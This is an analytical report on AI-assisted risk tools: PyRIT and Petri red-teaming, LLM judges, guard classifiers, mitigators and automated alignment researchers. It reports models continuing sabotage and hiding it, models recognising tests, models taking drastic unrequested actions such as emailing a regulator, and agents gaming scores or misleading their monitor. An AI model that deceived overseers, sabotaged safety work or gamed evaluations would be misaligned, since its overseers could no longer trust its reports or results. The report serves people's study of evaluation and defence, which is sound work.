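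One disagreement arose because most personas misread the question. The briefing said that 30% of victims pay and that those who pay lose $550,000. The question was about the $550,000, but most personas started from the product of the two figures, $165,000. Lorenz and Fritz found this in the written reasoning, reworded the question and ran it again, after which GPT-5.1 stayed within 6% of the human median. Reconvening a human panel would have taken weeks. However, the researchers had human answers that revealed the gap. In a scenario with only simulated experts, a misreading like this could make the total more than three times too low, and a reviewer would have to spot it without human answers for comparison.

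### Cheap and repeatable, but hard to calibrate

A human Delphi study usually takes three to four months. According to *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026), a workshop report, few experts know both AI development and the field where the harm would occur, and their time is expensive. Workshop participants thought simulated experts might replace or supplement human ones, provided they follow a structured process like those used with people. Murray and colleagues argue that a model only needs to match human forecasters to be useful, since it can supply thousands of estimates that no panel has time for. Every estimate comes with a prompt and written reasons, so critics can dispute a particular number and recalculate the result.

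It is hard to check whether a language model's estimates of rare harms are well calibrated, because there are too few outcomes to compare them with. A weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 20% of the days with a 20% forecast, which anyone can check within a year. But if a disaster has a 1% chance of happening each year, there is a 90% chance that ten years will pass without one. At 0.1% a year, the chance is 99%. A decade without a disaster therefore barely distinguishes the two estimates, although one is ten times the other. Repeating the prompt doesn't show whether an estimate is accurate, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time. Agreement with human experts is also weak evidence of accuracy when the experts have no outcomes to learn from.

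Model estimates are therefore most useful for finding which factors the result depends on, so that people know where to look for better data. A team can vary each factor within a wide range, compare models from different companies and see whether its decision changes. It should also replace estimates with measured failure rates wherever it can test the system. The company with the job-ranking program could measure how often a career break pushes an applicant out of the top thirty, but it would still have to estimate how many of those applicants would otherwise have got the job.

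## PyRIT and Petri: AI systems that test other AI systems

Measuring a failure rate takes many tests, and people are slow at writing test messages and reading the replies. Some tools use language models for both jobs. Suppose the company with the job-ranking program adds a chatbot for applicants' questions and worries that it might reveal one applicant's details to another. A testing tool would go about it like this:

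1. One model plays an applicant and sends the chatbot a message that might bring out the failure.
2. The chatbot, which is the *target* of the test, replies. The first model reads the reply and writes its next message, so the conversation can run for many turns.
3. An LLM judge reads the conversation and scores whether the chatbot gave away someone's details.

The tool can repeat this hundreds of times with different openings. Microsoft's PyRIT and Anthropic's Petri both work this way. Microsoft calls this red teaming, meaning attacking an AI system to find its weaknesses, and Anthropic calls it auditing. PyRIT mostly tests whether hostile users can get harmful output from a system, while Petri also looks for models that misbehave without being asked to.

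### PyRIT: six interchangeable parts

PyRIT is short for Python Risk Identification Toolkit. Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues (2024), in *PyRIT*, describe six components that testers can combine as they like:

| Component | What it does |
|---|---|
| Datasets | Hold ready-made test prompts and templates |
| Converters | Change a prompt before PyRIT sends it, for example by translating it or turning it into speech |
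| Targets | Connect PyRIT to the system under test, and to any models that help with the testing |
| Scorers | Rate each reply with a fixed rule, a classifier or a language model |
| Memory | Stores every message, in its original and converted forms |
| Orchestrators | Combine the other parts into a complete test, from a single message to a long conversation led by another model |

Microsoft's AI Red Team had used PyRIT in more than 100 operations by 2024. One was for the release of Phi-3, a family of small language models. The team spent six weeks preparing datasets and testing candidate models in 15 categories of harm, such as hate speech and election misinformation. PyRIT sent over a thousand prompts and scored the replies, though people ran some of the more skilled multi-turn attacks by hand. Between rounds, the developers retrained the models to fix the problems the red team had found,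 and harmful replies fell sharply in every category.

Lopez Munoz and colleagues warn that their percentages of harmful replies are inflated because they wrote the prompts to provoke such replies. If they also reused prompts between rounds, part of the fall in those percentages could come from models learning to refuse those particular prompts.

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), also from Microsoft, describes a shift from fully manual probing to red teaming with automated support. One benefit of automation is that it can repeat the same prompt many times. A language model can answer a prompt safely nine times and unsafely the tenth, so a person who tries it once will probably miss the failure.

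### Petri: an auditor, a target and a judge

A researcher using Petri starts by writing a *seed instruction*, usually a paragraph describing a scenario. In one example from Anthropic's *Petri* (2025), a patient believes a doctor is poisoning them through a drip. The scenario tests how the target responds to someone who may be paranoid.

The auditor model turns the seed into a full scenario. It writes the target's system prompt (the standing instructions a model gets before a conversation), plays the user and makes up what the target's tools return, such as the contents of an email inbox. If the conversation is unproductive, the auditor can go back to an earlier point and try something else. The judge then picks out relevant quotations from the transcript, writes a summary and scores the target from 1 to 10 on dimensions such as deceiving the user. According to Anthropic, collecting quotations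 first substantially reduces the number of details the judge invents.

Anthropic scored 14 models on 36 dimensions in the first published run of Petri. It repeated the tests with newer models in *Petri 2.0* (2026).

| | October 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Seed instructions | 111 | 181 |
| Models used as auditor | 5 | 2 |
| Models used as judge | 5 | 3 |
| Transcripts per target | 555 | 362 |
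| Sets of scores per target | 2,775 | 1,086 |
| Best overall results | Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5 | Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 |
| Notable for deceiving users | Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4 and Kimi K2 | Grok 4 |

Anthropic, which developed the tool, also made one of the two best models in both runs. To limit bias, it averaged the scores of judges from three companies. In the first run, Kimi K2 and another model often failed to use the simulated tools correctly, so their results are harder to interpret.

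Anthropic also looked at whether models working for a fictional organisation report wrongdoing to outsiders. Some reported even explicitly harmless secrets, such as a company quietly dumping clean water into the ocean. Anthropic suspects that these models were playing a part in a story. If so, a high score may partly measure how a model responds to a dramatic plot.

Petri has since reached version 3.0, and Anthropic has handed its development to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit, so that people outside the company will trust the results. The new version separates the auditor from the target so that users can change either, and it works with Bloom, a tool that tests a single behaviour in depth. Meridian Labs' *Inspect Petri* lists more than 170 seeds and 38 dimensions. *Audit tools of the trade* (Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic has used Petri to assess every Claude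 model since Sonnet 4.5, and that other researchers used it in 2026 for an independent safety evaluation of Kimi K2.5.

### Twenty-nine flags and nine real failures

Nobody can read thousands of long transcripts, so these tools depend on the judge. Even a good judge produces misleading totals when real failures are rare. Suppose 10 of 1,000 conversations contain a real failure, and the judge catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 2% of the rest. It flags 9 real failures and about 20 conversations without one. Only 9 of the roughly 29 flags are correct, so the precision is about 31%, and the flagged rate of 2.9% is nearly three times the true rate of 1%.

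A model with no failures would still get 20 flags. If the developers fixed half of the 10 failures, flags would fall only from 29 to 24, so a large improvement would look small.

A team that knows the judge's error rates can correct for them:

true rate = (flagged rate − wrong-flag rate) / (catch rate − wrong-flag rate).

In the example, this gives (0.0288 − 0.02) / (0.90 − 0.02) = 0.01, the true rate. But if the team believed that the judge wrongly flags 2.5% of conversations instead of 2%, the formula would give 0.4%, less than half the true rate. Reading all 29 flagged conversations is safer. To estimate how many failures the judge missed, the team would also need to read a random sample of the other 971.

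Judges also make mistakes when their instructions don't quite match the aim of the test. Lopez Munoz and colleagues tried PyRIT on Gandalf, a practice chatbot that guards a password, and report that it solved the first four of ten levels. In two of the printed conversations, the scorer records a success even though the chatbot misspells the password. It writes "COLOLOCO" for COCOLOCO in one and leaves an E out of WAVELENGTH in the other. Unless these are misprints, the scorer was checking whether the reply contained a password, not whether it was the right one. A simple text comparison would have caught both errors.

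Anthropic's launch post compares the models used as judges in Petri. When a model scored the same transcripts twice, the correlation between its two sets of scores was typically 0.75 to 0.85. GPT-5 rated OpenAI's models as less misaligned than the other judges did. Anthropic recommends that users read a representative sample of transcripts to check how well the judge performs.

Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) later checked judges against human labels in *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*. They labelled 65 transcripts that had been flagged because the target seemed to recognise the test. A judge that scored one dimension at a time agreed with the human labels better than Petri's default judge, which scores all dimensions at once. The sample contained only flagged transcripts, so it provides little evidence about unflagged ones. The researchers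 kept the default judge for "concerning", the dimension for dangerous behaviour in general.

*When No Benchmark Exists* (2026) found that differences between the target models accounted for most of the variation in scores on the "concerning" dimension, while the choice of auditor and judge had only small effects. This supports using the scores to compare models, but they could still be consistently wrong. Some of Petri's other dimensions failed the same checks.

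Many similar tools come with less evidence than this. CSET examined 23 red-teaming tools and related resources. More than half of those that can run tests use AI to score the results, but their documentation did not cover how reliable the scores are.

### A sabotage test with 297 scenarios

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body, tests whether AI models would sabotage research meant to make AI safer. According to Anthropic, the institute made Petri a major part of these evaluations. In its April 2026 paper, *Evaluating whether AI models would sabotage AI safety research*, four Claude models acted as research agents inside an AI company in 297 scenarios.

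The institute found no case in which a model started sabotage unprompted. The judge had flagged some, but reviewers read those transcripts and concluded that the judge had made errors.

In a second test, the researchers gave each model a work history in which sabotage was already under way. Claude Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage 7% of the time, compared with 4% for Sonnet 4.6, 3% for Opus 4.6 and 0% for Opus 4.7. Mythos Preview was also far more likely to present the work as harmless after reasoning about sabotage. Models may rarely start from such a history in practice, so UK AISI treats this as less direct evidence than the first test.

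### Somebody has to think of the scenario

Petri tests only what its seeds describe. Anthropic acknowledges that the models it used were poor at inventing realistic scenarios from scratch, although they could turn one good seed into many variations. It therefore has people write more seeds. It added 70 in January 2026 and invited outsiders to contribute others. This widens the coverage, but an auditor will find a failure that nobody has imagined only by chance. Elicitation tools such as Farsight could suggest ideas for seeds, though they also overlook some risks.

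Even when the behaviour under test stays the same, small changes in preparation can change the result. Slater and colleagues tested for reward hacking, which in their study meant using unintended workarounds to complete impossible coding tasks. They varied only the background material that the auditor received:

- A real codebase for inspiration lowered the average score from 4.8 to 1.3 in one pairing of auditor and target, and from 3.9 to 1.8 in another.
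- Transcripts of the target's earlier behaviour on a related benchmark raised the score in all four pairings, in one case from 1.7 to 6.1.
- The benchmark's abstract, without any transcripts, produced most of the same rise.

The target models were the same throughout, so a score of 1.7 or 6.1 reflects the whole test setup, not just the target. Each condition had only about 20 conversations, but these differences are too large to be due to chance. Slater and colleagues recommend careful pilot tests before relying on a measured rate.

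The choice of tool can also change the result. *ANCHOR* (2026) introduces an auditor that works with real coding agents in a live environment instead of simulating their tools. The models refused 20% to 79% of the time under Petri and never under ANCHOR. These figures come from ANCHOR's developers, but they are a good reason not to treat a high refusal rate in one tool as proof that a model is safe.

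### When the model recognises the test

A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use. Ahlqvist and colleagues cite earlier work in which some models expressed suspicion that they were being tested in 17% to 21% of audits. The talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* reports that evaluation awareness rose from 2% to 20.6% between an early and a late stage of one model's training. In the talk's examples, a model considers in its written reasoning whether it is being evaluated. Models may also notice a test without mentioning it.

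Anthropic's first response was to make Petri's scenarios more believable. People rewrote the seeds, and a second model checked the auditor's messages and sent back any that seemed implausible for rewriting. Together, these changes reduced signs of test recognition in Claude models by a median of 47%. The second model's check is off by default in the current version. More realism also made temptations easier for the target to miss, because they were hidden among routine material.

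Ahlqvist and colleagues had their auditor write several drafts of each message. A copy of the target criticised the drafts and picked the one most like real use. The researchers then showed the target a finished audit next to a real conversation and asked which was more realistic. A target that couldn't tell them apart would choose the audit about half the time.

| Target | Audit chosen, ordinary Petri | Audit chosen, improved drafts |
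|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10% | 26% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 2% | 7% |
| GPT-5.5 | 1% | 6% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 14% | 23% |

The method helps with all four models, but they still usually pick out the test. This result is closer to an upper limit on the problem, because a model that can spot a test when asked may not do so unprompted during a conversation.

The average "concerning" score rose for three of the targets when the tests became more realistic, but fell for GPT-5.5. Much of GPT-5.5's bad behaviour in ordinary audits consisted of drastic steps that nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator, and the realistic scenarios no longer provoked them. Sonnet 4.6 usually refused when the harm was explicit, but complied more often when it was part of routine work. Unrealistic tests can therefore make a model look better or worse than it is.

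Researchers at Anthropic found that Claude models also often mistake real harmful situations for tests. A model that behaves cautiously because it suspects a test might therefore be cautious in real emergencies too, but relying on that would be risky.

### The threat model inside the tool

A threat model describes who or what could cause harm, through which weakness and with what result. CSET argues that every testing tool has a threat model built in, through its prompts, the inputs it accepts and the way it scores replies. If this threat model doesn't match the danger a team is worried about, a good result may give false reassurance. For example, a tool might test whether an attacker can trick an office assistant into emailing out confidential files. That test would give little evidence about whether the assistant might delete important files while helping an honest employee.

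The same gap exists for the job-ranking program. PyRIT could test whether an applicant can manipulate the ranking, and Petri could test whether the program misleads the recruiter about how it works. Neither is designed to detect that the program lowers applicants by forty places for a career break. This happens without any attacker or deception, and each ranking looks reasonable on its own. The company would find the problem by comparing pairs of CVs that differ only in the career break.

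The developers reply that users can adapt the tools. PyRIT lets users replace any component, and Anthropic describes Petri's default seeds and dimensions as examples, not recommendations. This is a fair answer for teams with programmers, but CSET points out that teams without coding skills have to use whatever interface and threat model a tool comes with.

### From a failure rate to harm in use

A failure rate from these tools is a share of test conversations, and the testers chose those conversations because they might go wrong. To estimate failures in real use, a company also needs to know how often similar situations come up:

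failures per day = conversations per day × share that resemble the tests × failure rate.

Suppose the applicants' chatbot fails in 20% of tests and has a million conversations a day across all the companies that use it. If one conversation in 10,000 resembles the tests, it will fail about 20 times a day. If only one in a million does, it will fail once every five days on average. The test result is the same in both cases. The company would also need to know how much harm each failure does, since revealing an applicant's first name is less serious than revealing a medical condition.

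The rate can also understate the danger from a determined attacker. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, someone who tries 100 times has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once.

Finding no sabotage in UK AISI's 297 scenarios would not rule out a sabotage rate of about 1%, even if the scenarios were a random sample of real research work. They are not a random sample, so the rate in real use could be higher. In NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies the risk of losing control of AI, says it is very difficult to ensure that test results are informative much beyond the settings tested.

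A failure in a test shows that the system can fail in that way, at least under those conditions. The failure rate is also useful for comparing two versions of a system, provided the seeds, auditor and judge stay the same and the developers haven't trained the new version on the test material.

The company could also run the judge on real conversations, which would avoid artificial scenarios and the risk that the model recognises it is being tested. However, the judge's errors matter much more when failures are rare. If there were 20 real failures in a million conversations a day, the judge from the earlier example would flag about 20,000 conversations, and only 18 of them would contain real failures.

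## Mitigator models, guard classifiers and automated researchers

RiskRAG suggests mitigations in a sentence each and leaves developers to carry them out, but other tools do part of the work of reducing the failures that tests find. A *mitigator* rewrites a harmful answer before the user sees it, a guard classifier blocks it, and an automated researcher retrains the model so that it gives fewer such answers. *Taxonomy-Driven Analysis of Open-Source AI Risk Mitigation Tools* (2026) says that finding and mitigating harms by hand becomes difficult to scale as companies move generative AI from pilots into production, which is one reason to automate the work.

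### Rewriting a harmful answer

Candello and colleagues developed mitigators, which are small language models that run after the main one. A mitigator receives the user's prompt, the main model's answer and the kind of risk to remove, such as social bias or profanity. It then writes a revised answer. Because a mitigator is a separate program, a company could add one to a model it can't retrain.

To learn this, a mitigator needs examples that contain a prompt, a harmful answer and a better answer. The team found no suitable dataset, so it ran workshops to write examples, as described in *Collaborative Co-Design Practices for Supporting Synthetic Data Generation in Large Language Models* (Candello, Horesh and colleagues, 2025). Twenty people from four countries, including scientists, engineers and managers, met online for two one-hour sessions. In the first session, they wrote 94 questions.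 In the second, a week later, four groups each took one value, such as fairness or safety, and wrote harmful answers, criticised them and rewrote them, which produced 40 pairs of harmful and rewritten answers. For example, when the question was whether men make better parents than women, the harmful answer was yes, because men earn more, and the rewritten answer was that anyone can be a loving parent.

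A language model then imitated these examples to produce training data in bulk. Only a third of the generated responses (11,138 of 33,409) passed the team's quality filter, compared with 87.5% of the questions. For the fairness mitigator, the example answers came from a single group, which had written 11 pairs. The generated data had the same question formats and answer lengths as the examples, so it may also have the same gaps wherever that group overlooked something. One moderator found it very hard to tell which answers counted as aligned with a value.

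In a second workshop, on evaluation, seven colleagues imagined what an end user, a mitigator developer and a project leader would ask about a revised answer, and chose the criteria for judging such answers. Govers and colleagues merge the two workshops when they write in their review that these imagined people helped to co-design improved responses.

The researchers then tested a mitigator with 57 employees of one multinational company. Each employee compared an original answer with its revision for 12 prompts, three per criterion.

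| Criterion | Chose the revised answer |
|---|---|
| Fairness | 88% |
| Competence (removing the harm) | 66% |
| Relevance | 63% |
| Faithfulness (keeping the original meaning) | 51% |
| All 12 prompts | 66.8% |

The overall preference is statistically significant, but it depends heavily on which prompts the researchers picked. For competence, 90% chose the revised answer to a prompt about self-defence and 98% to one about moral values, but only 9% to one about patriotism. The overall competence figure would have been 94% without the patriotism prompt and about 52% with a second prompt like it.

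The faithfulness figure is hard to interpret. A revision can't be more faithful to the original answer's meaning than the original answer is, so participants who chose the revision must have understood the question differently. Some told the researchers that they saw faithfulness as overlapping with relevance.

Participants disliked revisions that avoided the question. When the prompt asked whether Harvard or Stanford was more prestigious, some preferred a flawed answer to a safe one about something else. In one example from the paper, a writer asks whether clothes affect how readers see an author. The original answer is rude but clear, while the revision begins "Dressing professionally has its place within literature" and never answers the question. Many participants wanted the mitigator to change only the harmful words. The study compared revisions only with problematic originals, so it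 doesn't measure how often a mitigator would spoil a good answer. A plain refusal would also have been a useful comparison, since it removes the harm with almost no effort.

### Where to set a guard's threshold

A guard classifier reads the user's message, the model's reply or both, and scores how likely the text is to be harmful. The system blocks anything that scores above a threshold. Suppose the company with the applicants' chatbot adds a guard to catch replies that reveal another applicant's details. The table gives invented results for 100 replies that reveal such details and 10,000 that don't.

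| Threshold | Leaks blocked | Leaks missed | Harmless replies blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 60 | 40 | 20 |
| 0.5 | 85 | 15 | 150 |
| 0.3 | 95 | 5 | 600 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 stops ten more leaks and blocks 450 more harmless replies. That is worthwhile if one leak is more than 45 times as bad as one wrongly blocked reply.

If the scores were accurate probabilities, the company could calculate the threshold directly. It would block a reply that has probability *p* of being a leak when *p* × *L* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *B*, where *L* is the harm from a missed leak and *B* is the harm from a wrong block. The threshold would be *B* / (*B* + *L*), or 0.01 if a missed leak is 99 times as bad as a wrong block. In the table, however, only 10 of the 460 replies that score between 0.3 and 0.5 are leaks, or about 2%. A score of 0.4 doesn't mean a 40% chance of a leak, so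 the company would have to choose the threshold from labelled examples.

One threshold can also produce very different error rates for different groups of users. Anthropic reports in *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) that its guards wrongly flagged 1.50% of the chemistry questions in MMLU, a general knowledge benchmark, and 26.05% of those in GPQA, a much harder science benchmark. If 1% of a service's harmless questions resembled the GPQA ones and the rest resembled the MMLU ones, the overall rate would be only about 1.7%, but a research chemist asking GPQA-like questions would have about a quarter of them wrongly flagged. Anthropic found that larger classifiers generally made fewer of these mistakes while resisting attacks equally well, and concludes that the smaller ones are not good enough at chemistry.

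Running a larger classifier on every message takes more compute, so the successor system described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) works in two stages. A linear probe, a classifier that uses the main model's internal calculations and needs very little extra compute, checks everything first. A stronger combination of classifiers then examines what the probe flags. The probe's threshold for flagging can be low because a false alarm at this stage only uses some computing time. But the second stage never examines an attack that the probe misses. If the probe catches 98% of attacks and the second stage catches 95% of those, the system catches about 93%.

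The developers compared four versions of their system and report that this one resisted attacks best and used the least compute, with an acceptable refusal rate on real traffic. They mainly measured how many serious weaknesses human attackers found per thousand queries. They counted queries only from users for whom the classifier refused more than 5% of messages. A stricter classifier pushes more users over that limit, which increases the number of queries and could make the rate of weaknesses look lower. Some refusals are correct, so the refusal rate is not an error rate. All these figures come from the developers. An outside tester would need new attacks to check the system's resistance, and a large set of harmless expert questions to check how often it refuses wrongly.

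Adjusting a guard's threshold does not help it detect a harm that it has no category for. *SingGuard-NSFA* (2026), which presents a guard for AI agents, compares the guard's list of risks with three lists from OWASP, a software security organisation. The guard's list covers eight of the ten main risks for applications built on language models, but only eight of 17 threats to AI agents and six of the ten main risks for agent applications. These counts do not measure how well the guard recognises the risks on its list. The guard is also designed to judge one turn at a time, so it would have difficulty detecting an attack that builds up gradually over a conversation.

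### Automated researchers and ten alignment failures

Mitigators and guards leave the main model unchanged, but in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026), AI agents changed the model itself. An alignment failure is behaviour that goes against what a model's developers intend. The Anthropic study covers ten, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and prompt injection (obeying instructions hidden in a document). An earlier agent, described in *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), reduced sycophancy, political bias and one kind of jailbreak, a prompt that gets round a model's refusals.

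In the main experiments, the agents worked on one failure at a time, in a small target model with 2 to 7 billion parameters:

1. Four agents surveyed the published research on the failure.
2. Five automated researchers, each running on Claude Opus 4.8, read the survey and the results so far. Each chose a training method and described it in a short paper.
3. A monitor, also Opus 4.8, read the code and approved or rejected it.
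4. The automated researcher trained the target model for about 30 minutes on one processor.
5. A separate program scored the trained model and posted the result where all five could use it.

They repeated the last four steps for up to 48 hours or until the scores stopped improving.

For each safety benchmark, the score is the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

closed fraction = (new score − original score) / (best possible score − original score).

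A model that goes from 0.6 to 0.9 on a benchmark with a maximum of 1 has closed 75% of the gap to the maximum. The automated researchers tried to raise the geometric mean of the fraction closed over three to five benchmarks. If a method closes 0.8, 0.8 and 0.1 of the gaps, the geometric mean is (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.1)^(1/3) = 0.40, while the ordinary average is 0.57. A method that leaves any benchmark unimproved scores zero, however much it improves the others.

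The evaluation also rejects any method that clearly makes the model worse at mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions. A method fails if the new model's 95% confidence interval on any of these tests lies entirely below the original model's. Methods that cause small losses can still pass, so the paper's phrase "largely preserving general capability" is more accurate than "preserving" in another edition, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (2026).

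The main danger in such a search is overfitting, where a method improves benchmark scores without improving the behaviour. To guard against this, Chen and colleagues used benchmarks from different sources for each failure. When they tried optimising for just one benchmark, the result didn't generalise. The agents had the names of the benchmarks but not the test questions, and the monitor prohibited training on benchmark data or on a stronger model's answers. The researchers also kept one benchmark for each failure completely hidden from the agents.

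On that hidden benchmark, the top method beat the untrained model for all ten failures. The researchers then picked one of the leading methods for each failure and tested it in Petri's simulated conversations, where it improved behaviour in almost every comparison. The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. This is good evidence that the improvements weren't confined to the benchmarks the agents had optimised for. The researchers didn't test whether the improvements would last through further training on other tasks.

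The researchers also tried a much stronger target, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had already received some alignment training. Claude Sonnet 5 spent about 60 hours creating training data for it. The agent's best solution used about 2,400 examples and reached an alignment score of 65%, compared with 72% for the released model. The agent optimised for the same Petri audit that produced the score, so a new audit would be a fairer comparison.

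### Thirty human ideas and 150 attempts

For comparison, Chen and colleagues collected 30 ideas from 28 human researchers, covering seven of the ten failures. Each researcher had at least a year's experience in technical AI safety and had written a paper on one of the failures. They had up to eight hours to develop an idea, which the team then implemented and tested on the same benchmarks.

The best automated method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours. For deception, Anthropic reports that the automated researchers closed 85% of the gap, while the human researchers closed 20%. On three of the seven failures, no human idea both passed the capability check and scored above zero.

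Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because the human researchers submitted an idea once and couldn't revise it after seeing a result. The automated researchers tried roughly 150 methods per failure and learned from each other's scores. Picking the best of many noisy scores also tends to overstate how well the winning method works. If 150 methods were equally good and random error had a standard deviation of three points, the top score would be about eight points too high on average. An error of that size is far too small to explain the gap for deception, but it could matter where the results were closer.

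The study therefore shows what cheap, repeated experiments can achieve, but not that the agents have better ideas than people. An automated researcher costs about $4 an hour to run, while the human researchers earned $150 an hour. Giving people the same feedback and number of attempts would show how much of the agents' advantage comes from their ideas.

In another test, 30 automated runs that started from a human idea did no better than 30 that chose their own direction. The researchers suggest that current agents may not need guidance from experienced people. However, all these runs began with a survey of human research, and the agents relied on it heavily. For sycophancy, 98% of their methods built on an approach that human researchers had published in 2023. In a comparison of only one run of each kind, the run without the survey closed 20.7% of the gap, compared with 29.4% for the run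 with it.

The method also needs a benchmark, so, like Petri, it can only deal with failures somebody has already thought of. The company with the job-ranking program could build a benchmark from its paired CVs, and an automated researcher could then look for training that reduces the career-break penalty.

### When the checker makes the same mistakes

A guard's average miss rate can understate how many harmful answers get through if the guard and the main model fail on the same material. Suppose a chatbot gives 100 harmful answers and the guard misses 10% of harmful answers on average. If the two models' mistakes are unrelated, 10 harmful answers get through. But if 50 of the answers involve a coded insult that neither model recognises, the guard misses all 50 and 10% of the rest, so 55 get through.

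Many guards are built on general language models from the same families as the models they may have to check. According to *TRACE* (2026), a benchmark for evaluating the safety of reasoning models, Llama Guard is based on Meta's Llama models and ShieldGemma on Google's Gemma. A guard could share weaknesses with other models in its family, although its extra training on harmful examples may prevent this. Choosing a guard from another family may not remove the problem, because ShieldGemma and the first three generations of Llama Guard all used the same public dataset, HH-RLHF, in their training.

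Some indirect evidence suggests that related models make related judgements. GPT-5 was lenient towards OpenAI's models as a judge in Petri, and Lorenz and Fritz's simulated experts agreed closely when they ran on the same model. Neither result measures how often a guard misses a related model's failures. A company could measure that by having people label its chatbot's harmful answers, then counting how many each of several guards misses.

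Using two guards helps most when their mistakes are unrelated. In that case, if each guard misses 10% of harmful answers, a system that blocks any answer either guard flags would miss only 1%. But if each guard wrongly flags 1.5% of harmless answers, the system would block about 3% of them.

The automated-researcher study has a similar weakness, because Claude Opus 4.8 proposed the methods, approved the code and checked the work for cheating. It found cheating in 39 of 1,601 cases (2.4%). In 26 of them, an agent resubmitted an unchanged model to try for a higher score by chance. In other cases, agents copied a benchmark's format in their training data or tried to mislead the monitor. The 2.4% excludes any cheating that Opus didn't recognise. The hidden benchmark gives some protection, because a trick that only raises the visible scores shouldn't raise the hidden one.

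Shared mistakes are more dangerous in research that has no such test. Bowkis and colleagues argue in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) that automated alignment research could produce convincing work with serious errors that both people and AI agents miss, even if no AI system is trying to sabotage it. Developers would then wrongly believe that their next model was safe. The paper is about future research programmes and does not measure current ones. Chen and colleagues accept that their results may not carry over to such work, because they chose failures for which benchmarks already existed.

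## What reviews have found about whether the tools work

The developers of PyRIT, RiskRAG and most of the other tools each tested their own tool. Other researchers have reviewed many tools together to see what evidence exists for them. Their reviews cover *responsible AI tools*, a wider class that includes checklists, documentation templates and software that compares how a model treats different groups of people. None of the reviewers counted AI-assisted tools separately, so their figures are only a rough guide to AI-assisted risk tools.

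### Usable or effective

*A Scoping Study of Evaluation Practices for Responsible AI Tools* (Berman, Goyal and Madaio, 2024) examines how people evaluate such tools. It distinguishes usability, which is how easily a particular group can use a tool, from effectiveness, which is the extent to which using it causes the desired outcome in a given setting. Suppose the company with the job-ranking program fills in a risk template in ten minutes and finds every question clear. The template is usable, but it is effective only if it leads the company to do something it would not otherwise have done, such as removing the career-break penalty.

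A tool can also have efficacy, meaning that it produces the desired outcome under ideal conditions, and still have no effect in an ordinary workplace. Farsight's randomised study is closest to a test of efficacy, because it counted the harms people listed in a study session rather than the changes they made at work.

Between October and December 2022, Berman and colleagues collected tools from earlier reviews and used them to design a keyword search of the ACM Digital Library, ending up with 243 tools. They removed 98, including 35 mathematical methods that were too technical to use directly and 17 sets of general principles. From the remaining 145, they picked 27 tools with 37 publications, aiming for a variety of makers, formats and stages of AI development. Because the sample was chosen for variety, it can show what kinds of evaluation exist, but its percentages can't be generalised to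 all tools.

Workshops were the most common method, used in nine of the 37 publications. Another seven contained worked examples, which only demonstrate the tool on a sample problem. Only four publications discussed effectiveness directly, and only two studied it, one in a classroom and one in a series of pilot workshops. The third asserted that its workshop guide was effective, and the fourth pointed out that user-focused measures capture only part of what makes a project succeed.

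The researchers did not record which tools use AI. None of their short descriptions of the 27 tools mentions using a language model to do part of the work, which is unsurprising because their search ended in 2022.

A good usability result can even be a bad sign. Many developers wanted their tools to fit easily into existing routines, but the tools are needed because those routines overlook harms. Gu and colleagues, whose study is in the sample, compared an automated tool with an interactive one and warned that automation could save time but reduce understanding, because people explored less.

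Most of the evaluations also had participants work alone. Richardson and colleagues told participants that they were their team's decision-maker and gave them a notebook with a teammate's analysis. This setup leaves out the hardest part of the job for many engineers, who may find a fault easily but fail to persuade a manager to delay the release.

To improve on this, Berman and colleagues want developers to write down a *theory of change*, a series of causal statements about how using the tool leads to its goal. Evaluators can then test each statement, or at least say which ones they are assuming. For a tool that lists the harms of the job-ranking program, it might look like this:

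| Step | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| The team uses the tool | Records of use |
| The team lists the career-break harm | Lists from teams with and without the tool |
| The team measures the penalty | Test results on paired CVs |
| The team changes the program | The old and new versions |
| Fewer applicants lose interviews because of a career break | Interview invitations before and after the change |

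The studies of AHA!, Farsight and the workshop tool mostly stop at the second row.

### What counts as validation

Kuehnert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *The "Who", "What", and "How" of Responsible AI Governance*, reviewed a much larger set of tools. They searched Google Scholar and Scopus for phrases such as "AI governance" and "responsible AI auditing", and kept the first 100 results for each. This gave 1,313 different papers, and they added tools from five earlier reviews. They then removed the many papers about using AI to audit or govern other things, such as company accounts, which left 416. Finally, they applied stricter criteria, including a clear statement of who uses a tool or at what stage, which left 226 tools.

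The researchers coded each tool by six roles, from company leaders to affected communities, and nine stages of an AI system's life. They also recorded whether each tool had been validated in any way, and 82 of the 226 (36.3%) had. They report 151 tools without validation, but 226 − 82 is 144, which matches their figure of 63.7%.

Other details suggest that the 36.3% is approximate. Two of the researchers independently labelled a small subset and agreed well on stages and roles, but they report no agreement figure for validation. They give *From ethical AI frameworks to tools* as an example of a validated tool, but it is a literature review, one of the five they took tools from. They describe PyRIT as tracking AI practices, but it is used to attack AI systems. FairTest, a program that looks for unfair patterns in data-driven software, is listed with both a preprint and a conference paper,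 so they may have counted it twice.

A bigger problem is that a tool needs little evidence to count as validated. A hypothetical case study or a test of the code is enough, and the 36.3% combines these with pilots in real organisations. Model cards, for example, qualify because their inventors wrote two hypothetical case studies. Kuehnert and colleagues also cite later research suggesting that the cards' emphasis on accuracy leads people to overlook harms that matter more to affected communities.

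"Not validated" is an equally loose label. It means only that a tool's own documentation mentions no validation, and outsiders may have tested the tool later. The share of tools that work could therefore be higher or lower than 36.3%.

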